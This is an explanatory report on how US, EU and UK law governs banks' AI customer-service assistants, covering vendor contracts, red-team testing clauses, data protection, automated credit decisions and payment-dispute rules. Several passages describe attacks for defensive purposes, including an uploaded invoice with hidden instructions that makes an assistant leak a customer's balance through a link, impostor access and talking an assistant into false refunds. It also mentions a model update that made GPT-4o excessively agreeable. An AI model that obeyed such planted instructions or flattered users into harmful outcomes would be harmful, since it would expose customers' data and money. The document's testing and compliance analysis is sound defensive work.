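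For ongoing monitoring, banks often rely on an independent accountant's report on the vendor's security controls. The report may confirm that the vendor restricts staff access and records changes to its software, but it won't normally cover whether a customer can talk the assistant into granting a refund. The bank therefore also needs adversarial test results and figures on disputed refunds.

*Termination* is easier if the bank prepares for it at the start. The bank should own its test cases so that it can run the same attacks on a replacement and compare the results. It should also be able to export its chat records and the documents in the assistant's index. Customers need another way to report errors during the switch.

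None of this advice binds banks, but the Bank Service Company Act does, and it lets the banking agencies examine many of the services that outside companies perform for banks. It is less clear how far down the chain of suppliers examiners would go. A vendor whose chatbot handles card disputes is a more obvious candidate than the developer of a model that thousands of businesses use.

### Looser guidance proposed in 2026

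On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed replacing the 2023 guidance. They called the existing guidance "overly detailed", according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal would replace the detailed advice for each stage with four components: assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. It omits the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring.

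The agencies would also drop the category of *critical activities*. They currently expect closer oversight of these activities, partly because of their effect on customers. Banks would focus instead on *higher-risk* relationships, where a disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or would be materially likely to do material harm to the bank's finances.

The word "disruption" fits an outage better than a manipulated assistant, which may run normally while it opens false disputes. False refunds of $150,000 a month would hardly threaten a large bank's finances. The bank could therefore rate the vendor as lower-risk even though many customers depend on it. The legal criterion might still apply, for example if the assistant caused the bank to mishandle genuine error claims under Regulation E.

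Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, which would spare banks some paperwork. But small banks could lose a bargaining tool, because today they can show a reluctant vendor that their supervisors recommend considering audit rights.

The proposal could make shared testing easier, since it recognises that banks can manage supplier risk through a consortium or use outside auditors' work. Twenty banks that rent the same assistant could jointly pay for one thorough red-team test of the standard version, then each test only its own tools and limits. The FDIC is working with trade associations on a voluntary standards body and a certification programme for suppliers, according to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* (2026). A certificate might save a supplier from answering the same security questions repeatedly, but it couldn't cover a refund tool that one bank added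 later.

Smaller banks often buy assistants through their *core service provider*, the company that runs their main account records. Regulators issued a statement on these companies alongside the proposal. The regulators were concerned that these providers sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). The OCC had earlier heard complaints about restrictive contracts, nondisclosure agreements and banks' limited access to their own data (FindKnowDo, *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*). Some community bank executives want regulatory standards to address the added risk from vendors' AI (Ni, 2026, *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*).

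The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish the new text.

### DORA's binding contract terms

EU banks have less freedom to give up these rights in negotiations. DORA has applied since January 2025 and covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT), including chatbot vendors and companies that rent out models. The EBA published guidelines on suppliers in September 2026, but these cover non-ICT services (Morrison Foerster, *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management*, 2026). If a bank hires an outside call centre to take over difficult chats, the EBA guidelines would probably apply to the call centre and DORA to the chatbot.

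Every ICT contract must describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, set service levels and provide for the return of the bank's data. The supplier must also help when an incident affects its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. DORA adds stronger terms for services that support a *critical or important function*. A function qualifies if its disruption would seriously harm the bank's finances or services, or if performing it badly would seriously impair the bank's compliance with financial law. Unlike the US proposal, this definition expressly covers a service that is running but works badly. An assistant that explains fees would rarely support such a function, but one that handles most reports of unauthorised payments might.

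For such functions, the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor must have unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. A bank could argue that an audit includes simulated attacks on the assistant, while a vendor could argue that it only means inspecting records, so it's better to settle this in the contract than during the first test. The supplier must also cooperate with any threat-led penetration test the bank has to carry out.

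The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract an important service and on what conditions. Under a 2025 regulation that supplements DORA, the supplier must notify the bank of material changes to its subcontracting. The bank can object, and it can end the contract if the supplier goes ahead anyway. These rights would help if the supplier switched to another model developer, but they might not if the same developer replaced its model, because the subcontractor would still be the same company.

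Another term partly fills this gap by requiring suppliers of important services to report developments that could materially affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. But if the only service level is that the assistant answers within three seconds, a model that is easier to trick can still meet it. A bank could therefore also set a service level for resisting an agreed set of attacks.

The bank also needs an exit plan for important services, and the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. The bank must keep a register of all its ICT contracts and provide it to its supervisor on request. For important services, the register includes subcontractors that effectively underpin the service, so a supervisor could find the model developer and cloud host there. The register identifies companies and services but doesn't show which version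 of the model customers are talking to.

### Supervisors' oversight of critical suppliers

The EU and the UK also oversee some suppliers directly, because one supplier's failure could affect many banks at once. DORA lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate critical ICT suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. Their first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including large cloud providers but no company that mainly develops language models. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would have over cloud providers, even though some of their EU subsidiaries are on the list.

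In the UK, the Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle entities as critical third parties in July 2026. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a standalone model developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

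Google and Microsoft also develop models, and cloud companies sell access to other developers' models. UK oversight covers only the systemic services that a designated company provides to the financial sector, so it would cover a model only if regulators counted access to that model as one of those services. Financial Reporter's *FCA and Bank of England agree new rules for third parties* explains that designated companies must give the regulators regular assurance, carry out resilience tests and report major incidents. These duties could help keep thousands of assistants online, but they would do little to reveal that one bank's assistant treats false stories as true. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

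### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act requires developers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks, to document each model, publish a summary of its training material and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. If the bank buys a finished assistant, that information goes to the vendor, so the bank should require the vendor to pass it on.

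The most capable models have further duties attached because they may pose *systemic risk*, meaning harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this risk when a developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train the model. The developer must then:

- evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
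- protect the model against cyberattack.

The tests focus on dangers to society. A voluntary code of practice for developers lists four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The list does not cover risks such as a customer lying about a £25 payment. Developers must make their record of adversarial testing available to the EU's AI Office but do not have to share it with banks, although many publish some results.

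Even the full record would not show how the bank's assistant behaves, because the developer tests the model with the developer's own instructions and without the bank's dispute tool. Huyut found that the software around a model can change how often it breaks the rules. Suppose the developer reports that attackers override the model's instructions in 1% of attempts. If the bank's transaction search takes the customer's identity from the login, those attackers still can't read anyone else's account. But if the vendor has instructed the model to believe what customers say happened, far more than 1% of false claims may succeed without anyone overriding its instructions. The bank or vendor can use the developer's record to choose attacks to try, but still has to test the finished assistant.

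Outside the EU, a bank may have even less official information to draw on. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap.

### The clauses a bank needs for red-teaming

*Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026), an opinion article, argues that banks are becoming accountable for systems they didn't design and can't inspect, and that they need to ask vendors hard questions. Those questions are easier to ask before the bank signs the contract. For an assistant that can open disputes, five contract clauses would cover most of what a red team needs.

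The first is *permission to test*. The vendor should confirm that the developer and cloud host also allow testing, because a developer's terms may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. Automated abuse detection could also wrongly flag the testers as criminals and suspend the account. If the vendor uses one account for all its clients, one bank's test could cut off the others. Testing a separate copy of the assistant with invented customers avoids this, but the copy should have the same model version, instructions, filters and tools as the live one. The clause should also let the bank use outside testers and show the results to its supervisors. In return, the vendor can reasonably ask the bank to keep unfixed flaws confidential.

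*Notice of changes* should cover standing instructions, filters, search settings and tool descriptions as well as the model. Thirty days' notice of a planned model change would give the bank time to test the new version while customers use the old one. The vendor should be able to make urgent security fixes without advance notice, but should report them the same day. The bank also needs the right to switch off the dispute tool if the new version fails its tests.

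*Logs* should contain everything the model received, including retrieved documents and merchant names, as well as its tool requests and their results, the filters' decisions and the exact versions in use. The chat alone is not enough to diagnose an attack hidden in a payment reference. The contract should also set a deadline for the vendor to hand over logs after an incident, because an attack can spread within days.

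The clause on *time to fix* should set deadlines the vendor can meet. Because the vendor can't retrain another company's model, the clause should require the vendor to contain the problem. The vendor might have four hours to disable a tool that exposes other customers' data, and ten working days to stop the assistant from revealing the bank's dispute rules. If the vendor misses a deadline, the bank should be able to suspend that function without paying for it and, after repeated failures, end the contract.

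The last clause covers *retesting*, and it should specify how many attack attempts must fail before the bank accepts a fix. If an attack worked in 1.5% of tries before the fix, 50 failed attempts afterwards would be weak evidence, because an unfixed assistant would block all 50 almost half the time. About 200 failed attempts would bring this chance down to 5%, if the attempts are independent. The testers should vary the attack's wording, since a filter may block only the original sentence, and include honest customers' requests in case the fix makes the assistant refuse them. If the fix fails, the vendor should pay for further rounds of testing.

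### When the model changes without notice

Suppose the bank tests its assistant with 400 false disputes in March, and 20 lead to a refund, a rate of 5%. In May the developer updates the model without changing its name. The new model is more accommodating and asks customers for any details missing from their stories. The rate rises to 15%, but the bank's file still shows 5%. If fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month at $25 each, the monthly loss rises from $1,250 to $3,750.

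Ordinary quality checks would probably miss this. If one chat in 500 is fraudulent and employees read 200 random chats a week, they will see no fraudulent chats in about two weeks out of three. They may also give the new model better marks because it is friendlier.

An update can also break the software around the model. For example, the vendor's software might transfer a customer to staff whenever the model writes a particular code word. If the new model writes "I'll connect you to a colleague" instead, the software doesn't make the transfer, and a customer whose card was stolen is left waiting.

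Developers can miss such changes too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. It began withdrawing the update within days and later said its pre-release checks had included no specific test for this behaviour. A dispute assistant that tends to agree with users could accept more false claims.

Many developers offer dated versions of their models, which stay the same until the developer retires them. A bank can require its vendor to use a dated version, so that it can plan for most changes that would otherwise come unannounced. But the vendor may still edit its own instructions or filters without telling anyone, and the developer will eventually retire every dated version.

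The bank can look for unannounced changes by running the same 100 attacks every night on a test copy that receives every update the live assistant does. If 5% of attacks normally succeed, it should see about five successes a night. If it sets an alarm at 11 successes, chance alone will trigger it on roughly one night in 90. If the success rate rises to 15%, the alarm has about a 90% chance of going off on the first night, again assuming independent attempts. After an alarm, the bank would need the logs and version numbers to find out whether the developer, the vendor or its own staff had changed something.

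## Handling customer data and automated decisions

Banks in the United States, the EU and the UK must by law protect the customer data their assistants handle and regularly test that protection. The rules don't explain how to test a conversation, and a leak alone doesn't prove that a bank broke them. EU and UK law also restricts what an assistant may decide about a customer without human involvement.

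Suppose a customer tells the assistant in her bank's app that she wants to borrow £8,000 for a car, and that she has been off work since an operation but goes back in March. The assistant looks up six months of her transactions and replies that she wouldn't qualify.

In the EU, the main law on customer data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. US banks follow the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, under which regulators wrote Regulation P, which covers sharing customers' information with other companies, and a set of security standards for protecting that information.

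### What the customer types and the assistant retrieves

Under both versions of the GDPR, a bank needs a *lawful basis* for each use of personal data, chosen from a short list of permitted grounds. To answer the loan question, it can rely on the ground that covers steps a person requests before entering a contract. To reuse the chat later to improve the assistant, it would probably rely on its *legitimate interests*, which it has to weigh against the customer's.

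The operation is harder to deal with because health information is *special category data*, which a bank needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, to use. This bank never asked about her health. A warning above the chat box won't stop everyone from volunteering such details, so the bank has to decide in advance how to remove or protect them.

A bank must also use only the data it needs, a principle called *data minimisation*. To give a rough answer about a car loan, the model doesn't need a list of 400 transactions, some of which may show payments to a pharmacy, a church or a trade union. The bank's software could summarise the list and give the model two figures, such as average monthly income of £2,100 and outgoings of £1,850. This would also keep any prompt injection in merchant names or payment references away from the model.

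If a use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people, the bank must first write a *data protection impact assessment*, which sets out the risks and the measures against them. An assistant that reads many customers' accounts would usually need one. A bank that writes "the assistant will not disclose other customers' data" in the assessment needs some basis for the claim, such as red-team results, though the GDPR doesn't require these. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts using the data.

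US privacy rules require much less at this stage. Regulation P requires no lawful basis and sets no general limit on how much of a customer's own data the assistant may read. According to eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, it also protects only people who use a bank for personal, family or household purposes. Regulation P does not cover a self-employed plumber's data when she asks the assistant about her business account.

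### How long to keep the logs

The full logs that help staff investigate an attack contain much of the customer's data. The GDPR lets a bank keep personal data only as long as needed but sets no fixed period, so each bank has to choose one and justify it. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* also set no fixed period but require proper disposal. The other US banking agencies have close equivalents.

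Deleting logs early limits the harm if someone steals them, but it also destroys evidence. A bank could keep the full log for 90 days, then delete the text that the model read and wrote, and keep the record of its actions for six years, the usual time limit for suing over a contract in England. It could make an exception for conversations that a customer disputes or a filter flags. The drawback is that if staff discover in the fifth month that hidden text had manipulated the assistant, they can still see what it did to the account but can't read that text.

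Under the GDPR, customers can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which the bank generally has a month to provide. That would include the chat logs and any conclusion the assistant recorded, such as "unlikely to afford £8,000".

### What the supplier may keep and use for training

The chatbot vendor and the model's developer may each keep a copy of the chat. In the US, a bank normally has to let customers opt out before it shares their private information with an unaffiliated company. The CFPB's *Exception to opt out requirements for service providers and joint marketing* waives this requirement when the company performs services for the bank, if the bank gives customers a privacy notice and signs a contract that bars the company from using the information for other purposes.

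Another exception covers work such as servicing a customer's existing account. It doesn't require that contract clause, but the CFPB's *Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* still restricts how the recipient uses the data.

Regulation P doesn't mention training AI. A vendor that uses the chats to correct this bank's assistant is arguably still doing the work the bank hired it for. Using them to improve a model that the vendor sells to other banks would be much harder to justify. If the contract only bans "other purposes", the bank and vendor could disagree about which of these uses it allows, so it should mention training explicitly.

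Under the GDPR, the vendor is normally a *processor*, which may use the data only on the bank's instructions. If the vendor trains its own product on the chats, it needs its own lawful basis for doing so, and the bank needs one for sharing them. Deleting the chats later may not remove their contents from the trained model, because someone might still be able to get it to repeat a detail, such as a customer's operation. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

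### Wiretap suits over chat vendors

In California, a vendor's ability to train on chats can also lead to a lawsuit. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law, forbids outsiders to read messages in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). If 10,000 customers each had one chat unlawfully read, they could claim at least $50 million.

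A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so plaintiffs usually argue that the vendor eavesdropped and the business helped. Courts have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is an outsider, according to a National Law Review article on a suit over Google's call-centre software. Under the *extension* test, a vendor that only stores the conversation for its client is like a tape recorder, so it isn't an outsider. Under the *capability* test, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes. Courts have increasingly let suits proceed on that capability alone, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

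In August 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss a claim against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant had handled a customer's call to Domino's (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). A year later, another judge let similar claims against Otter.ai proceed (Dinzeo, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, 2026).

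These were early rulings, in which judges assume that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. Businesses have done better when courts have looked at evidence or other exceptions. A retailer won after an expert showed that its chat vendor couldn't have read messages in transit, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026). In a 2026 case against the dental company Heartland, a court applied the federal wiretap law's exception for ordinary business use. It considered the vendor's use of calls to refine its AI "at minimum incidental" to the service, Inside Class Actions reported.

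None of these five cases concerned a bank's assistant, but a bank that rents one from a vendor has a similar arrangement. The bank can reduce the risk by telling customers about the vendor and getting their consent before the chat begins, and by having the vendor stop using the data for its own purposes. Security testing would not help, because this law is about consent and an assistant could violate it without ever leaking data.

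### When a reply becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer explicitly consents.

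An AI assistant's estimate may count as an automated decision under EU law even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

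Banks can measure how much their staff rely on an assistant by tracking how often they overturn its estimates. If loan officers overturn 2 of every 1,000 negative estimates, the bank will find it hard to argue that the officers make the decisions. Overturning 150 would be better evidence of independent judgement, though the bank would also want to know whether the officers had time to read the cases.

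The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). A bank may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect customers, provided it tells the customer about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

The privacy regulator explains how it reads the new rules in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, where ADM stands for automated decision-making. This guidance is still a draft. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. A system that only applies a rule set by a person isn't making its own decision. On this reading, the outcome for the car loan depends on what the assistant does:

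| What the assistant does | Is it an automated decision with significant effects? |
| --- | --- |
| Summarises the customer's spending | Probably not |
| Explains that the loan requires an income of £20,000, when the customer says she earns £15,000 | Probably not, because a person set the rule |
| Analyses her transactions and refuses her application | Yes |
| Analyses her transactions and tells her she wouldn't qualify, before she has applied | Unclear, but quite possibly |
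| Gives its analysis to a loan officer, who reviews the case before anyone replies | No, if the officer really reviews it |

The example is the fourth case. The bank can argue that it has not refused the customer, since she can still apply. But she has received a conclusion based on an analysis of her finances, and many people would give up at that point. Her argument seems stronger if the assistant is the main way to apply. The bank could avoid much of the problem by having the assistant state the published criteria and offer both a formal application and a conversation with staff.

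A language model may also write "you wouldn't qualify" to a customer even if it isn't connected to the bank's credit rules. The customer might reasonably believe the bank had turned her down, but the bank would have no credit assessment to explain and probably no process for her to contest the answer.

Her remark about the operation creates another difficulty in the UK. A bank generally can't fully automate a significant decision based even partly on special category data, unless the customer explicitly consents or a narrow exception applies. Because the language model processes the whole chat as one text, the bank can't easily show that the remark played no part in the decision. It could if separate credit software made the assessment using only her income, outgoings and the loan amount.

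These rules still apply when staff check decisions only occasionally. Under the ICO's draft, a trained person with the authority to change the outcome should review each decision before it affects the customer. The customer also needs information about her own case, not just the general privacy notice, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them.

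An assistant that writes a plausible reason after the decision may not meet that standard, because the reason may be unrelated to how the credit software reached its result. The explanation should come from the software's records. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated refusals of credit cards. US law has no general equivalent to Article 22, though lenders there must give reasons for refusing credit.

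### The duty to test security

The US security standards bind banks, even though they are called "guidelines". The OCC can enforce them against a national bank in the same way as its general safety standards, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023).

Under the Federal Reserve's version, a bank must regularly test the key controls, systems and procedures that protect customer information. Its risk assessment should determine how it tests and how often. People independent of those who run the security programme should carry out or review the tests. The bank must report on the programme to its board or a board committee at least once a year, and the report should cover test results.

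The standards leave the bank to determine which controls are key, which for an assistant depends on its design. If the transaction search takes the customer's identity from the login, the code that does this is a key control, and an engineer can test it without holding a conversation. If the model supplies the account number, the model's behaviour is a key control, and the bank can't test it properly without using prompts designed to make it fail. A bank with the second design has a good case for treating red-teaming as part of a binding duty, even though the standards never mention it.

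Article 32 of the GDPR has much the same effect. It requires security that suits the risk, including, as appropriate, a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating" whether the measures work. The UK GDPR imposes the same duty. A bank would struggle to argue that an assistant with access to accounts needs no testing. However, it can choose which attacks to test, how many attempts to make and what counts as a pass.

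### An impostor and a hidden instruction

Under the US standards, banks must consider controls that "authenticate and permit access only to authorized individuals" and adopt them if appropriate. This wording covers the case of a man who phones the bank's assistant, gives his former wife's name and date of birth, and hears her recent transactions. The standards also mention people who seek information by fraud, but only in connection with employees who might give it to them. An assistant isn't an employee, so when a bank replaces its call-centre staff with one, the same risk remains but only the broader wording covers it.

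The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also makes it a crime to obtain customer information from a bank by deception, but that provision applies to the caller, not the bank. Courts have generally not let customers sue banks under the Act, so the former wife would probably need a claim under state law.

In 2019 Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million under Article 32 of the GDPR for a very similar weakness in a call centre with human staff. Callers could obtain customer data by giving just a name and date of birth. A court cut the fine to €900,000 the next year but agreed that the company had broken the law. A bank would probably be in breach too if its conversational AI released customer data after equally weak checks.

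The second failure can happen even when the identity check is perfect. A customer logs in and uploads an invoice that contains hidden instructions. Following them, the assistant ends its reply with a link that includes her balance and recent payments in its web address. When she taps the link, her browser sends those details to the attacker's website.

A bank that tested only its identity checks would have missed this attack, because the right person was logged in throughout. The broader US duties still require a bank to identify "reasonably foreseeable" threats to customer information and design its security programme to control them. Article 32 likewise covers unauthorised disclosure however it happens. Few banks could now call such an attack unforeseeable, since Positive Security and Blue41 have published working examples against real banks. In May 2026 the ICO also included indirect prompt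 injection in a warning about AI threats and recommended access restrictions and penetration tests, according to Digital Watch's *ICO warns organisations about growing AI cyber threats*.

For both failures, the law requires sensible prevention and regular testing in advance. It doesn't require a bank to prevent every leak, or to show a regulator its test results before launch unless the regulator asks. The results become more important after a leak. In another ruling in December 2023, about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate. A bank that had tried both attacks on its assistant and fixed the problems it found would have evidence to show the court, and would also face fewer leaks and breach notices.

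### What regulators have decided about chatbots and agents

Privacy regulators' recent decisions and guidance on chatbots and agents mostly concern AI developers or apply to every industry, and none of those described here is specifically about a bank's assistant. In 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for failures that included processing personal data without a lawful basis.

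In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). The changes include clearer information about how the developers use the data, so banks that rent their models may find it easier to get answers about this. The ICO is still checking whether the developers keep their promises. It had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that bypassed protections, and its director of technology regulation warned that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

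On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The document is not binding but sets out how the ICO thinks existing law applies (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It contains 30 requests for evidence, by Rijo's count (2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). They cover how firms keep one user's data separate from another's and how they keep logs that reveal tampering. A bank could usefully answer both questions about its own assistant now, since replies to the call will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

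According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), the ICO will take that code into account when it enforces the law, but was still preparing it in August. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Until the final guidance is published, a UK bank has to work from the legislation, the draft guidance and examples from other industries.

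## Checking what the assistant tells customers

A bank is generally responsible for what its assistant tells customers, much as it is for what its staff and website tell them. The US, UK and EU rules mostly concern results, such as whether the bank misled a customer, paid a refund on time or let the customer reach a person. Few of them require a bank to test the assistant's answers in advance. A customer who tricks the assistant into making a promise has a much weaker claim than one who honestly believed what it said.

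### The airline that blamed its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involves Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that explained this policy.

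In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

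The legal ground was *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. In a similar case, a bank that had tested its assistant and fixed the errors it found could argue that it had taken reasonable care. A bank could also argue that a customer who knew the answer was wrong did not reasonably rely on it.

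The ruling came from a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims, and it doesn't bind courts there or anywhere else. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada did not explain why it should escape liability, and it relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether a clear disclaimer would have helped.

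Air Canada did not describe the chatbot's technology, so the ruling doesn't deal with software that composes its own replies. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on tools programmed in advance.

A bank in London or New York would still be unwise to copy Air Canada's argument. Courts there already hold companies responsible for what their employees say and what they publish on their websites, and the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the company being an airline. Banks also have specific duties under financial law, some of which apply even if the assistant's answers are all true.

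### "I didn't make this payment"

Suppose a US customer logs in on Monday 7 December 2026, selects a $42 debit-card payment to Northgate and types "I didn't make this payment". She has now given the bank everything Regulation E requires in a notice of error. The login identifies her and her account, and she has selected the payment and explained what is wrong. She doesn't have to use the word "dispute" or fill in a form.

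Whether the message starts the legal time limit depends on where the bank accepts such notices. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, part of its official interpretation of Regulation E, lets a bank require customers to use a particular phone number or address. The bank must then have reasonable procedures for referring customers who try another route. An assistant that can't take disputes is therefore lawful if it reliably tells her where to report them. If the bank has no such requirement, or has told customers to report errors in the chat, the time limit starts when it receives her message.

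The bank then has ten business days, until 21 December, to finish investigating. If it needs longer, it can credit her account by that date and take up to 90 days from her message, until 7 March 2027. The usual limit for a longer investigation is 45 days, but it is 90 for debit-card purchases.

Small differences in wording matter:

| What the customer types | Is it a notice of error? |
| --- | --- |
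| "Did my payment to Northgate go through?" | No, she is only checking whether the bank made a payment |
| "What is this $42 payment to Northgate?" | Probably, if she is trying to find out whether it is an error, but the bank can meet its duty by giving her the information on time |
| "I didn't make this payment" | Yes |
| "I've lost my card" | Not by itself |
| "I've lost my card and someone may have used it" | Yes |
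| "Forget it, my son bought something there" | No, this withdraws her notice, though she can usually raise it again within the original 60-day period |

The second row is easy to miss because an engineer might classify the message as a simple question, which the assistant would usually answer in seconds. But if the assistant can't identify the merchant and the conversation ends there, the bank may have an unanswered notice of error that isn't in any employee's queue.

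The assistant could mishandle the message "I didn't make this payment" in several ways. It might reply that Northgate is a hardware shop and that the payment was approved, then close the chat. It might say that it has opened a dispute when the request to the dispute system failed. Or it might tell the customer to contact the shop first. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks, says that a bank may not require a customer to contact the merchant, file a police report or visit a branch before investigating. A language model could easily suggest any of these steps because they are common advice elsewhere.

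None of these mistakes extends the bank's deadline. If nobody has investigated or credited her account by 21 December, the bank has broken the rule, even if it later turns out that her son made the purchase. She can sue for her losses, $100 to $1,000 in additional damages, and legal costs. A court can award her three times her losses if the bank failed to credit her account in time and did not investigate in good faith.

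The bank has a defence if the violation was an unintentional error that happened despite procedures "reasonably adapted" to avoid it. A bank that had tested its assistant on hundreds of ways of reporting an unauthorised payment, fixed the failures and repeated the test after each model change would have a much better defence than one that relied on the vendor's assurances.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, where the same message may have a different effect. A customer who disputes a charge on her statement normally has to send a written notice to a particular address within 60 days. An electronic notice meets this requirement if the bank has said it accepts electronic notices and explained how to send them. A chat message may therefore not count as a valid notice of a billing dispute. It could still count as notice that someone has used her card without permission, and federal law caps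 her liability for unauthorized use at $50. The safest design is for the assistant to pass every apparent dispute, on either kind of card, to the disputes team.

### Unfair, deceptive and abusive practices

Broader US bans cover other wrong answers. A practice is *deceptive* if it misleads or is likely to mislead a customer who interprets it reasonably, on a point that matters to the customer's decision. This applies even if the bank did not intend to deceive anyone. If an assistant says a transfer has no fee and the bank then charges $30, the answer could be deceptive even if the bank's website lists the correct fee.

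A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss per person can count as substantial injury if it affects many people. Suppose an assistant keeps answering questions about a wrongly charged $35 fee with the same help page and never offers to connect customers to an employee. If 10,000 customers give up, they lose $350,000 in total. The bank would struggle to argue that customers could have avoided the loss if the chat was the only practical way to complain.

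*Abusive* practices include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, or of the customer's reasonable reliance on the bank to act in their interests. An assistant that says "I'll find the best account for you" but always recommends the one that earns the bank most could fall under this ban. The fault would be in the bank's instructions, so testers would find it faster by reading them than by attacking the assistant.

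These bans don't fit every failure caused by a hostile user. If a user pretends to be a software tester and gets the assistant to write that all overdrafts are free, the reply is false but has misled nobody. The failure is more serious if honest customers can get the same reply with ordinary questions.

### Refusing or discouraging a borrower

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific main reasons, or to explain how to get them. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application. A statement that the applicant "did not meet our internal standards" is not enough.

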